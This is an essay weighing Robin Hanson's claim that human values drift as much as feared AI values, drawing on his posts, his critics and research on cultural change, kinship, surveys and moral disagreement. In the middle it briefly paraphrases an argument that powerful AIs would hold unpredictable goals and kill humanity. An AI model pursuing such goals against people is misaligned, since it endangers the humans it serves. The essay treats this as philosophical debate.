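# Have human values changed as much across generations as Robin Hanson claims?

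## What Hanson claims about changing values

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who writes about the long-term future. He argues that human values have changed enormously over history, that they will keep changing faster and faster with or without artificial intelligence, and that people who fear AI for its different values mostly fear change in general. Critics answer that a shared human nature has limited how much human values vary, and that an AI need not have that nature. Judging between them requires knowing how much values have changed, which values changed, and whether anything limits change in human values that would not limit it in an AI's.

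Value drift is change over time in what a population, or a line of agents, values, whatever the cause. It sounds alarming because standard decision theory splits a choice into beliefs, which an agent should revise as it learns, and values, which stay fixed. An agent that saw its values about to change would, by its present values, want to stop the change. Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, a summary of one of Hanson's talks, cautions that people often use "values" more loosely, for things such as symbols that a faction rallies around.

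*History as Evolution* (Nunn 2022) uses the standard anthropological definition of culture, which covers the knowledge, technology, values, beliefs and norms that people can pass on to each other and to later generations. Cultural evolution is change in these socially learned things as people copy some more than others and some last longer. Cultural plasticity is the degree to which upbringing and surroundings can shape what humans value.

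### The argument of 2023

In April 2023, while a petition to pause AI research was circulating, Hanson argued from three assumptions: that humans are culturally very plastic, that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change, and that those technological and economic rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If all three hold, he concluded, our descendants will soon have very different values, perhaps within the lifetimes of some people now living, and will be "unaligned" with us in much the sense that people fear AI will be.

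In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson says that the world used to double in size about every thousand years and that its economy now doubles in under twenty. Because growth has already sped up fiftyfold, he expects another jump at least as large.

At fifty times today's rate, a decade would hold 500 years of change at the present pace. At a hundred times, it would hold a thousand years, the figure Hanson uses when he wonders how older minds would fare in such a world. By his figures, the economy has doubled perhaps ten times in the last two centuries and hardly at all in the eight before them, whereas a thousand years at one doubling every twenty years would bring fifty doublings. If values change in step with the economy, the values of people in that future would differ from ours several times as much as ours differ from those of people in the year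 1000. But Hanson says only that the rates "roughly" match, and he offers no unit for measuring a change in values.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Hanson makes at least four distinct claims about history, and evidence for one may not support another.

Hanson's plainest claim is that values have changed a lot. In *Old Folks See Culture Change* he lists changes he has seen in his lifetime. Religion, patriotism and militarism have declined greatly. Parents are now expected to give their children far more attention. Marriage used to be the foundation of adult life, and is now something people do once they have established themselves. Preparing for a career takes longer. People accept homosexuality and transsexuality far more, and condemn sexist and racist language far more strongly. National cultures have merged into a global one, above all among elites. He says nobody planned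 these changes or checked the results afterwards, which he finds shocking.

Of the changes on the list, losing one's faith or love of country looks like a change in what a person cares about for its own sake, while a longer education may reflect an old ambition pursued under new conditions. Hanson recognizes this difficulty. Because he accepts standard decision theory, he has to treat the new "values" as subgoals that serve some deeper, constant value. He suggests that people may fundamentally want the respect of their associates and adopt whatever earns it.

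He also claims in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (May 2024) that changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason" and come instead from a crude and ancient habit of copying successful people. He argues that the capacity to copy evolved before the capacity to reason, that people commonly use reason to justify decisions they reached in other ways, and that evolution would have left people to copy where their reasoning is least reliable, above all on shared norms. In a 2024 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), he questions the story that philosophers' arguments turned people against slavery, saying that it is very hard to find an antislavery argument that people had not already known for a long time.

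*Why Modernist Value Changes?*, a later post, complicates this. Hanson listed sixteen possible causes of modern value change and polled people on them. Among the causes that loosen old values, respondents put doubt about the supernatural first, at 100 points, and growing confidence in rational analysis second, at 85. Such polls are thin evidence, and Hanson admits that historians would have been better judges. He still uses the results to build an account in which traditional authorities lost status, reasoners gained it, and people then trusted reason with questions it could not handle. In that account, reasoning did help to cause the change, but Hanson denies that the reasoning was any good, which is harder to show.

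Hanson also claims that the change has no clear limit. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases several of Hanson's 2023 conversations about AI, including one in which Hanson asks the AI researcher Katja Grace to agree that human values could, over time, change to any degree. Hanson had been more careful in *How Plastic Are Values?*, written after he read the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on how people learn to enjoy what once hurt them. There he called human preferences surprisingly plastic but "not completely plastic", and thought it likely that culture cannot make people like just anything. This more modest claim may be all he needs, since limits hardly matter if they still allow values that we would find horrible.

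Hanson's last claim is that human descendants would therefore be as unaligned as AI, but this inference is weak. Someone can accept that human values drift without limit and still think that an AI's values would start further from ours or drift faster. In April 2023 Hanson himself named three differences: people would make AI descendants from "metal and math" instead of by sex and parenting, the feared change comes implausibly fast, and a single dominant AI is less likely than a world of many agents to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubted that the first could matter much. Most people who replied to him said that even unaligned humans would share far more with us than an AI would. He complained that they could hardly explain why, but that does not make them wrong. To support his claim, Hanson also relies on the view that AIs will inherit much of what humans value, and the history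 of human values cannot establish that.

### From 2012 to 2025

Hanson made this argument before the current AI boom, in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, a short reply to a book chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the danger from machines that surpass human intelligence. The reply starts from three long trends. Human capacity has grown. Its growth has sped up in steps, with the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry. Values have also changed, and they changed faster when capacity grew faster. Hanson argues that since lifespans have not shrunk, each lifetime now includes more change, and older people increasingly live alongside younger people who are more powerful and whose values they dislike.

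Hanson then quotes a passage in which Muehlhauser and Salamon describe machines that outdo humans at everything and might destroy what humans value as a side effect. He replaces the machines with "descendants", and the passage still reads naturally. He concludes that artificiality is mostly irrelevant. The person who reposted the comment answered that a nuclear weapon or a computer virus could also be called our "descendant", but nobody would adopt the same policy towards it as towards a grandchild. This objection seems right, because swapping the word shows only that the worry takes the same form in both cases, not that it is equally likely to come true.

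In the same reply, he used the term "value totalitarians" for central powers that would control everything that affects values to prevent unwanted change. He doubted that such control was feasible and disliked the concentration of power it would require, but accepted that it was one of the responses to consider. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (April 2023), he accused people of "othering" AIs, or treating them with suspicion as a hostile group, partly from prejudice and partly from fear of change. He similarly conceded that a proposal to halt all change before it takes civilization somewhere bad might deserve a hearing, but wrote that AI was not the fundamental problem.

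By September 2025 Hanson had turned the argument into a reductio in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's new book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his paraphrase, they argue that knowing what process shaped a mind does little to help predict what it will want in new circumstances. For example, nobody could have foreseen from natural selection that humans would want sucralose, or sex with contraception. They conclude that nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are powerful, and that most of the things they might want would lead them to kill us. They add that minds that feel joy or embody value are rare, so the AIs will probably not be among them.

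Hanson replies that this argument proves "way too much", because the same steps apply to any descendants whom selection or training has changed. One could divide all such future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", then argue that we cannot predict what they will want and that they will be stronger, so they will kill us and we must prevent them from existing. He considers the objection that AI will change faster, and answers that human culture will change fast too, and that clock time matters less than the pace of events for the creatures living through them. He also considers the objection that human desires are less pliable than an AI's, and answers that culture makes humans quite pliable.

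This reductio works only if its premises hold about as well for humans as for AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that future humans will have roughly the same brain that produced present human values, so we can predict a fair amount about them. Hanson guesses at this reply when he says he suspects they see culture as minor relative to DNA. The review therefore rests on his claim about limits, which it asserts in one sentence. One reader raised a different objection, using a comparison to engines. Random changes to a blueprint will ruin an engine, but it doesn't follow that every redesign will, so on this view the danger lies in change that nobody steers.

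### Cultural drift

Since 2024 Hanson himself has worried about unsteered change, which he calls cultural drift. The term is narrower than value drift. In the Rutt interview he separates change that follows a program selection favored long ago, change caused by current selection, and everything else, and he counts only the last as drift. If neighbours with better-adapted customs replaced a farming people, the resulting change in values would be value drift but not cultural drift.

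*Our Big Oops* explains why he regards the remainder as dangerous. He compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only while its speed, its steering and the bends ahead are within certain ranges. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, all reluctant to change, and their surroundings changed slowly. War, famine and disease soon removed any that went wrong. Since then nations have absorbed the villages, and elites have merged into something close to a single world culture. Wealth and peace have weakened selection. The environment changes far faster, and activists win admiration for changing norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Shared norms can now drift far before anything corrects them. Hanson takes falling fertility as the most plausible symptom, and expects population, then the economy, then innovation to decline.

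This seems to conflict with a preference he expressed in 2023. By Lantz's account, he would rather our descendants fill the galaxies with values very unlike ours than have humanity stay home and keep them under control. His most confident prediction was that they would be adapted to their circumstances. The two positions are compatible if he judges values by how adaptive they are, since he could then accept strange descendants who thrive and still object to a strange culture that is dying out. He writes in *Our Big Oops* that lineages that adapt badly disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through a lineage needs it to last.

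Adaptiveness does not explain Hanson's attitude toward the Amish and the Haredim, the strictly Orthodox Jews. Both groups double about every twenty years, and he expects them or others like them to dominate the world within a few centuries if present trends continue. That would be success by the standard of adaptiveness, but Hanson regrets it because these cultures do not share his devotion to open inquiry. When Ivan asked why someone so relaxed about AI descendants should care, Hanson answered that people should first avoid extinction, then choose the few things they most want to survive and package them with something adaptive, without trying to freeze the rest.

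In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after the interview, Ivan suspected that the reasoning was circular, since the wish to shield cherished values from selection is part of what makes a culture maladaptive. The ranking does seem coherent, but it makes it harder for Hanson to call concern about the values of AI prejudice. Once he grants that people may reasonably prefer some values in their descendants and work to promote them, a person who worries about AI's values is doing the same thing with a longer list. Hanson can still object that the list is too long or that promoting it would require too much sacrifice.

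### More control or less

In *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) grants for the sake of argument that Hanson is right about the past, and right that human values, left alone, will drift into something worthless to us. His example of worthlessness is the paperclipper, an imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips. If our great-grandchildren will be the equivalent of paperclippers, then Hanson's forecast gives a person who wants the future to contain anything of value a reason to exert more control over it, not a reason to worry less about AI.

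Hanson often points out that we are here because our ancestors did not prevent us from existing. Carlsmith replies that nearly any creature is glad that nobody steered the world towards creatures with other values. Beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be glad of it too. A better test is whether the ancient Greeks, after learning the facts and thinking them through, would be glad that they had left our values alone. One traditional answer is that they would, because Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong if someone explained why. Hanson cannot give that answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with the change in values. He seems to hold both that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection and that we should copy their restraint.

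Control in Carlsmith's sense can leave room for changes that people would endorse on reflection, so it need not fix today's opinions for ever. It also need not involve brainwashing. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create one person, and you divert it to a button that will create another, you have not tampered with the first person's mind. Carlsmith is still uncomfortable with shaping future people's values, and credits Hanson with noticing why. But Hanson gave better reasons against control in 2012, when he argued that it would probably fail and that attempting it would give too few people too much power. Neither reason depends on whether human values have changed.

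## How much values have changed

Hanson assumes that values have changed greatly, at rates that roughly followed the economy. This is hard to check because most past generations were never surveyed. Researchers can compare populations alive today and infer past values from them, or they can count words in old books. For the last fifty years or so, they can also compare how successive samples of people answered the same question.

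### Reasoning back from people alive now

If two populations once had similar values and now differ, at least one has changed, and their combined change is at least as large as the gap between them. The gap doesn't show when the values changed, and it leaves out any change the two populations shared.

Joseph Henrich has made the best-known argument of this kind. Psychologists mostly study people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, whom Henrich calls WEIRD. By world standards, these people are unusually individualistic, less obedient, and more willing to trust strangers. Henrich argues that farming favoured dense kin groups held together by clans, shared households and marriage between cousins. People who grow up in such groups are rewarded for loyalty and deference to elders, and have little reason to trust outsiders. From late antiquity, the branch of Christianity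 that became the Roman Catholic Church undermined these groups by banning polygyny, legal adoption and marriage between cousins, eventually as far as sixth cousins. It also encouraged couples to choose each other and set up their own homes. By 1500, much of Europe lived in nuclear households. Henrich hypothesizes that people's psychology then adapted to having to deal with strangers.

Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, including Henrich, tested this hypothesis in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019). They measured Church exposure as the number of years a place had spent under the medieval Western Church, and adjusted the country figures for migration after 1500. Their index of kinship intensity combines cousin marriage, polygamy, extended families living together, clans, and marriage within the community, based on ethnographers' descriptions that date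 on average from about 1900. They compared both measures with 24 psychological outcomes. Some of these are clearly values, such as how important people think it is to teach children obedience, or whether they would lie in court for a friend whose reckless driving had killed a pedestrian. Others are habits of thought or behaviour, such as whether people pair a rabbit with a dog or with a carrot, and how many New York parking tickets a country's UN diplomats left unpaid.

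Across countries, 500 more years under the Western Church were associated with a difference of 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations in four of the outcomes: commitment to the existing social order, the importance of tradition, the importance of creativity, and trust in outsiders relative to family and neighbours. When the team compared people in different regions of the same European country, using 440 regions in all, 1,000 more years were associated with a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations in individualism, conformity, trust and expectations of fairness.

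The two results use different standard deviations. The first measures the spread between national averages, and the second measures the spread between individuals. A gap of a tenth of the individual-level standard deviation is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the region with longer exposure would outscore a random person from the other region about 53% of the time. Schulz and colleagues still call the effect large, because all of Europe was Christian by 1500 and the comparison leaves out differences between countries.

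Two of their other comparisons suggest that the differences are not just an artifact of questionnaires. Among adults born in the same European country to immigrant parents, a thousand more years of Church exposure in the mother's homeland was associated with a difference of 16 to 29% of a standard deviation, so something must have passed down within families or communities. In Italy, the use of cheques instead of cash rises from under 30% in the provinces with the most cousin marriage to over 60% in those with almost none.

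### Whether the Church did it

Schulz and colleagues concede that they cannot firmly establish the causal chain without a decisive natural experiment. Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, suggest that Church leaders may have written into law a change in family life that was already under way, or that some third factor may have driven both. They also object that the measure of exposure to the Church counts only the years in which a ruler enforced its marriage rules, because rulers may have been more willing to enforce them where kin groups were already loose.

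They then reran the comparison across countries, using a family tree of languages as a control because neighbouring and related nations are not independent cases. Each extra century under the Western Church was associated with a fall in kinship intensity of 0.23 standard deviations without the control and 0.06 with it.

Henrich (2022), in *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data*, replied that his critics had attacked his weakest evidence and ignored the comparisons within Europe and among immigrants' children. He also argued that controlling for language removes part of the effect being tested, because the Roman Church arrived in Kent and the English later spread their language and Church together by conquering their neighbours. That seems right in principle, though it does not show how much of the drop from 0.23 to 0.06 is explained this way. The most striking evidence he accused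 them of ignoring, which was already in his book, is that German dialects came to name in-laws by adding an affix to the terms for close family, much as English speakers call a spouse's sister a sister in (canon) law. The one exception is Yiddish, whose speakers were not under the Church.

Another part of Henrich's reply is weaker. Passmore and Watts cited a study of Roman funerary inscriptions as a sign that at least one kind of cousin marriage was already rare before the Church acted. Henrich reworked the inscriptions and estimated that cousins made up 28.8% of marriages in northern Italy and 25% in Spain. But the same arithmetic gives 72% for Noricum, roughly modern Austria, which suggests that the estimates depend heavily on his assumptions. Fenggang Yang, another commentator in the symposium that carried Henrich's reply, noticed that some of the regional correlations in Henrich's book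 depend on including Turkey. Without it, the link between cousin marriage and trust disappears from the simple plot. Schulz and colleagues did find such a link when they compared regions only within countries, but they found no significant link with individualism in that stricter test.

The size of the change doesn't depend much on its cause. Italians who keep their savings in cash differ from Italians who write cheques, whether or not the medieval Church is responsible. But the cause does matter for Hanson's claim about rates of change. In Henrich's account, kin groups dissolved while Europe was still a relative backwater. If he is right, one of the largest known shifts in values took place during centuries of slow growth and helped cause the fast growth that followed. If family ties instead loosened because markets and towns spread, as often happens today, values and the economy changed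 together, and the case fits Hanson's claim better.

### How much intentions matter

Populations also differ in how much a person's intentions affect moral judgments of what they did, though many psychologists had assumed that intentions mattered in the same way everywhere. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, read short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and the rural community of Storozhnitsa in Ukraine. In each story someone struck a person, poisoned a well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. The researchers varied whether the person did it on purpose or by accident, or had a motive for doing it or a reason not to. Listeners rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved,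 and how it would affect the person's reputation.

Overall, the odds of a judgement one step harsher on a five-point scale were five times as high when the act was intentional. They were 20 times as high for theft, 7 times for poisoning and only 1.5 times for the food taboo. The effect of intent was strongest in the two Western societies. It was not statistically significant overall on the Fijian island of Yasawa or among the Himba of Namibia. In those two societies and among the Hadza of Tanzania, it made little or no difference whether someone had poisoned the well deliberately. Insanity and honest mistakes were strong excuses in Los Angeles but no excuse on Yasawa, while self-defence made judgements milder in every society.

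With about 32 people per society, the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that there is no effect. Barrett and colleagues' statistical model gives a better idea of how much societies vary. In a society one standard deviation below the average, intent would multiply the odds by about 3, and in one the same distance above, by about 8. So intent usually shifts judgments in the same direction, but how much it matters differs a good deal. A later review, *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, points out that people everywhere judge some cases by actions and outcomes alone, as Americans do with speeding. Cultures may therefore differ mainly in how many cases they treat this way.

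Barrett and colleagues suggest that the heavy Western emphasis on intentions may have developed within the last few thousand years, perhaps because courts in large societies need explicit standards of evidence. They call this conjecture, and their data cannot show when the emphasis arose. The small-scale societies they studied are also modern, with their own histories, and nobody knows how closely their judgements resemble those of anyone's ancestors.

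### Counting words

In *Twentieth century morality*, Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019) tracked how often 304 moral terms appeared in English-language books from 1900 to 2007, using Google's collection of scanned books. They sorted the terms into one set of general moral words, such as "good" and "evil", and five sets for harm, fairness, loyalty to the group, authority and purity. For each year, they calculated each term's frequency as a percentage of its peak, then averaged the percentages in each set.

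The sets of words followed different trends. General moral words and purity words fell steeply until about 1980 and then rebounded. Group words rose steadily throughout the century. Harm words declined slowly until about 1960, with brief rises around the world wars, and rose sharply after 1980. Authority words peaked in the late 1960s. The fairness words did not rise and fall together at all, so the average for that set means little. Wheeler and colleagues had expected a morality of individual rights to replace one of social order, as earlier word counts had suggested, but they did not find this.

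The authority peak also shows a problem with using word counts to measure values. The words that rose most in that set included "defy", "disobey" and "rebel", in a decade when many people were losing respect for authority. A sermon against rebellion and a manifesto for it add equally to the count, because the method measures how much authors wrote about a subject. It also counts "group" and "nation" as loyalty words, though they have many uses unrelated to morality. Wheeler and colleagues add that published books are not always popular books, that the collection may contain a growing share of scientific writing, and that American publishing gained influence over British during the century. Because they scaled every word to its own peak, their curves show the timing of a change better than its size.

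*Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to get closer to what people thought. It starts from modern experiments in which volunteers report the words that come to mind when they see a word such as "smoking". The share of those responses that are moral words, such as "bad", is the concept's moral relevance. Nobody ran such experiments in the 1850s, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the associations from American texts of each decade, and applied it to more than 20,000 concepts over 150 years. Over that period, diseases became more morally relevant, while supernatural beings, such as gods, devils and ghosts, became less so.

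The estimates correlate at about 0.67 with associations that people gave between 2011 and 2018, so they capture a little under half of the variation. Estimates for earlier decades are harder to check, but they change in plausible ways during wartime, when countries and alliances in conflict take on more moral weight and a worse moral reputation. The estimates are better evidence than raw frequency, but they show only which things Americans saw in moral terms, and a society could start to moralize smoking without caring any more or less about health than before.

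### Asking the same question for fifty years

Surveys measure approval directly, but only for the recent past. Since 1973, the US General Social Survey has included a question on whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes, or not wrong at all. About 11% answered "not wrong at all" in 1973, about 13% in 1990, and about 58% in 2018. The figure was slightly above 60% in 2021, when most of the survey moved online because of the pandemic. Few attitudes on record have changed so fast. The rise has since stalled or partly reversed. In Gallup polls, which word the question differently, the share of Americans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023 and was still 64% in 2025.

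Americans' views on adultery changed little over the same decades. In the General Social Survey, about 70% said in 1973 that it is always wrong for a married person to have sex with someone other than their spouse, and about three-quarters said so in 2018. A general loosening of sexual morality would have changed this view too.

Values have also changed differently across other countries. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had diverged, most of all between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. The sharpest divergence was over homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide, abortion and the importance of obedience in children. Europe, the Americas and Oceania grew steadily more permissive on these, while the other regions changed little.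 Neighbouring countries grew more alike. The overall divergence is hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim that national cultures are merging into one, though he says that above all of elites, and national averages could diverge while elites converged.

Change may be more general on smaller matters. The main result of a 2025 study is also its title, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. The study covered 150 everyday norms and was based on a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies.

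A country's average values can change without anyone changing their mind, as older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Sociologists call this cohort replacement. If people settle their values by early adulthood and keep them, a society's values can change no faster than its population is replaced, however fast the economy grows.

Separating replacement from changes of mind requires panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly. The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014, in which people answered three times at two-year intervals. They reasoned that if people lastingly change their minds, their second answer should predict the third much better than the first does. If people waver around a settled view, both should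 predict it about equally well. Across 183 questions, the results fitted settled views better. Most of the apparent change was temporary or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among the young, and on public behaviour and high-profile issues. Panels this short cannot show what percentage of a fifty-year trend comes from replacement, but if few adults lastingly change their minds on most questions, replacement must account for much of the slow change.

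Population turnover alone cannot account for the change on same-sex relations. Roughly half of American adults in 2018 were not yet adults, or not yet in the country, in 1990. If the older half had kept the views of 1990, when 13% saw nothing wrong with such relations, and every newcomer had approved, approval would have reached only about 57%. Since many newcomers did not approve, a large number of older people must have changed their minds. Adults can therefore revise a moral judgement within a couple of decades, though on most subjects they seem not to.

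### Do values keep pace with the economy?

Hanson's claim requires values to change a lot, and to change more when the economy grows more. Survey evidence offers some support, because countries with similar income per head have held similar values for the last forty years. But this links values to the level of income, and doesn't show whether faster growth brings faster change. Incomes rose by similar amounts in Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, yet acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. Over the same years, Canadians came to put less weight on teaching children to work hard, while people in Hong Kong put more. The US economy grew by more than half between 1973 and 1990 while opinion on same-sex relations barely changed, and then opinion shifted within a generation.

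These cases count against a tight link, but they do not refute a rough one over thousands of years, which is all Hanson asserts. Testing for a rough link would require a common scale of value change, which does not exist. Standard deviations between countries, odds of a harsher verdict, percentages of a word's peak frequency and shares of survey respondents cannot be added into a total for one century and compared with the total for another. The evidence does establish that some values have changed a great deal, a few of them within one adult lifetime, while others in the same societies hardly changed, but it does not provide an overall rate of change that anyone could multiply by fifty.

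## Whether fundamental values changed or only their application

People hold a fundamental value for its own sake, and a derived value because of a more basic value together with beliefs about the world. In 1750 a good doctor might bleed a patient with a fever, and today a hospital would dismiss a doctor who did. Doctors in both periods want the patient to recover, but they disagree about what bleeding does. Someone who looked only at the practice would wrongly conclude that medical values had changed.

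People with constant aims should change their derived values whenever they learn something or their circumstances change. If the changes Hanson points to are mostly of this kind, they give little reason to expect descendants with alien values.

A change that starts in beliefs or circumstances can still eventually change fundamental values. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a process it calls intrinsification, in which people come to want for its own sake something they first wanted as a means. A miser, for example, comes to love money for itself. Similarly, people can adopt a custom for a practical reason, and their grandchildren can revere it without ever having heard that reason.

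### What Grace and Mowshowitz objected

In one of the 2023 conversations that Lantz paraphrases, Katja Grace suggested that instrumental values change a lot while a core, such as experiencing happiness, has changed little. She would not mind coming to like different foods, for example, as long as she could still eat food she liked. Hanson answered that the ancients did not care much about happiness compared with us. He has a case if happiness means feeling good, but the Greeks did prize it if the word covers living well. Aristotle reports that nearly everyone called the highest good *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness", though he himself took it to be a life of excellent activity, which is more than a pleasant state of mind.

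Hanson also doubted that people can tell which of their goals are fundamental, such as whether they want profit in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to profit. Grace agreed that this is hard to know, but she was fairly sure that a world where nothing happened except a number growing in a ledger would lack whatever she cares about. This seems a fair answer, because people can notice that something is missing without being able to define it. It shows that some futures would be worthless to her, but not that she shares core values with people of the past.

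His most troublesome reply concerns how abstractly to describe a value. Someone might accept the loss of a song if people still like hip hop, the loss of hip hop if people still like music, and the loss of music if people still enjoy something complex and difficult that lets them show skill. Hanson sees no principle for where to stop. Grace said that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value, but that doesn't tell them which level of description is right. Hanson added that people's choices reveal their values precisely only for options similar to those they have faced, and nobody has had to choose between music and some unknown successor to it. The same problem affects comparisons with the past, because any two generations can be made to agree or differ by describing their values abstractly enough or in enough detail.

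Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI will very probably destroy everything of value, objected that most people of the past would, on reflection, endorse most of our values, including our rejection of slavery. He told Hanson that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock of our world and see a lot of good in it. He also said that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilization that had the values of China in 2000 BC. That is a separate claim, since we might tolerate their values even if they would not tolerate ours.

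### When people agree on the facts

We can test whether a disagreement is fundamental or derived by checking whether it survives when both sides believe the same facts. The psychologist Karl Duncker argued in 1939 that it usually does not. Ragsdale, in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, recounts Duncker's example of lending at interest, which people in biblical times condemned as usury and people today accept. In Duncker's account, early borrowers were mostly in desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting them. Under capitalism, the borrower invests the money and the lender takes a fair share of the profit. Duncker concluded that lending had become a different act, so people had not changed how they valued the same act. When Ragsdale asked people to rank "equality" among other values and explain what they meant by it, he similarly found that those who ranked it high tended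 to mean something different from those who ranked it low.

The usury example is weaker evidence for Duncker's thesis than it seems, because medieval canon lawyers also condemned interest on loans to prosperous merchants. More fundamentally, if the meaning of an act includes everything a person associates with it, then people who judge it differently are always judging different acts, and no evidence could count against the thesis.

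The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for such evidence among the Hopi of the American Southwest in a study published in 1954. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that they soon died, and an informant told him that nobody objected. Brandt checked whether some belief explained this, such as that animals feel no pain or that an afterlife would make it up to the birds, but his informants believed neither. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude". The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams used Duncker's point about meaning to reply that outsiders can never be sure they are discussing the same act as the people they study. But if that were so, nobody could use anthropology to show agreement either.

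Brandt's evidence is thin, since it comes from one observer's interviews and people can fail to object to something without approving of it. But a similar change took place in England. For centuries crowds paid to watch dogs attack a chained bear, almost certainly knowing that it felt pain, until Parliament banned the sport in 1835.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias built a larger case on research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen into honour among white Americans in the South. Nisbett and Cohen trace southern honour to settlers from herding districts of Britain, where a man who looked weak could lose his animals to thieves. In one experiment they sent employers two versions of a letter from a fictitious job applicant. In one version he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, and in the other he had stolen a car when his family needed money.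 They assessed 112 replies across both versions. Southern employers were significantly more sympathetic to the killer than northern ones, but responses to the car theft did not differ by region.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, which Doris co-wrote, argues that the gap between the regions isn't due to ignorance of some fact. People in both regions would agree that the dead man had insulted the applicant, and southerners could learn how much violence their code causes and still prefer death to dishonour. Herding has almost disappeared from the South as a way of life, so the attitude has outlived the conditions that gave it a purpose.

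Doris and his colleagues also gave Chinese and European-American students a story in which the authorities frame an innocent man for murder to prevent a deadly riot. The Americans tended to say this was wrong and the Chinese tended to say it was right, though the two groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the man and the riot's victims would suffer. They may still have disagreed about a factual question they weren't asked, such as whether the authorities would get away with it.

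In *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, Fitzpatrick (2014) reports that some critics think the honour studies may show only that southerners forgive violence more readily or permit more of it. He also points out that the Chinese students blamed the townspeople for the innocent man's punishment, which suggests that they also saw something wrong in it. On his reading, both groups value individual liberty and communal harmony but disagree about how to weigh one against the other.

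That may be enough agreement for Fitzpatrick, who wants to defend objective moral truth, but it does not answer Hanson. Two people can agree on everything worth having and still want opposite things done, because they weight those things differently. How much weight a person gives a stranger's life or an animal's pain against their own pleasure is as fundamental as whether they give it any weight at all.

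Fitzpatrick's main reply is that most moral judgements are quick intuitions that people absorb from the norms around them. People could examine those intuitions through reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Disagreements between people who have never done this are weak evidence of whether they would agree if they did. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* answers that the method probably would not bring agreement. The long disagreement between utilitarians and Kantians, who have had plenty of time to reflect, supports this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) judges that confident estimates of how much disagreement would survive ideal conditions may be premature, partly because philosophers have not settled what counts as a failure of reasoning. For example, many treat emotion as a distorting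 influence, while others think emotions help people see what matters.

### What earlier people would think of us

Mowshowitz's claim is harder to test because it depends on what earlier people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith's hunch is that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks or hunter-gatherers would be by our values if they reflected on them, even leaving our wealth aside. He also notes that which kinds of value change count as rational may not be an entirely empirical question.

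The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested to Hanson that Plato might be completely disoriented here at first, but that after a decade our world would seem ordinary to him. That is probably true, but ten years among people with other values can change a person's values as well as inform him. A modern visitor who spent ten years in Sparta might come to find the treatment of its helots ordinary. Hanson suggested that, given enough time, people might adapt to most strange futures and come to approve of them. If getting used to something counts as endorsing it, people could be said to endorse nearly any change in values.

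Giving Plato only information, without the decade of company, creates another problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* cites Connie Rosati's argument that a fully informed version of a person might be so different psychologically that the actual person would have little reason to be moved by what that version wants. A Plato who had learned everything we know about biology, history and other religions would be a poor representative of fourth-century Athens.

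### Slavery

Slavery is the most important case for both sides, and Aristotle's defence of it in the *Politics* combines factual claims with value judgements. His factual claims were that some people can follow reasoning but cannot deliberate for themselves, that such people are better off with a master, that households need living tools, and that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. His value judgements were that those who can deliberate should rule those who cannot, and that a good life for citizens requires leisure, which other people's labour must provide.

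Aristotle's factual claims are false, or became false with the invention of the power loom. He partly recognized the weakness of the first, since he admitted that war enslaves people who are not slaves by nature. Later in the same work he recommends offering slaves their freedom as a reward, which would not benefit someone who needed a master. If his facts were corrected, much of his case for slavery would fail without any change in his values. To that extent, Carlsmith's traditional story, in which Aristotle comes to reject slavery, is plausible.

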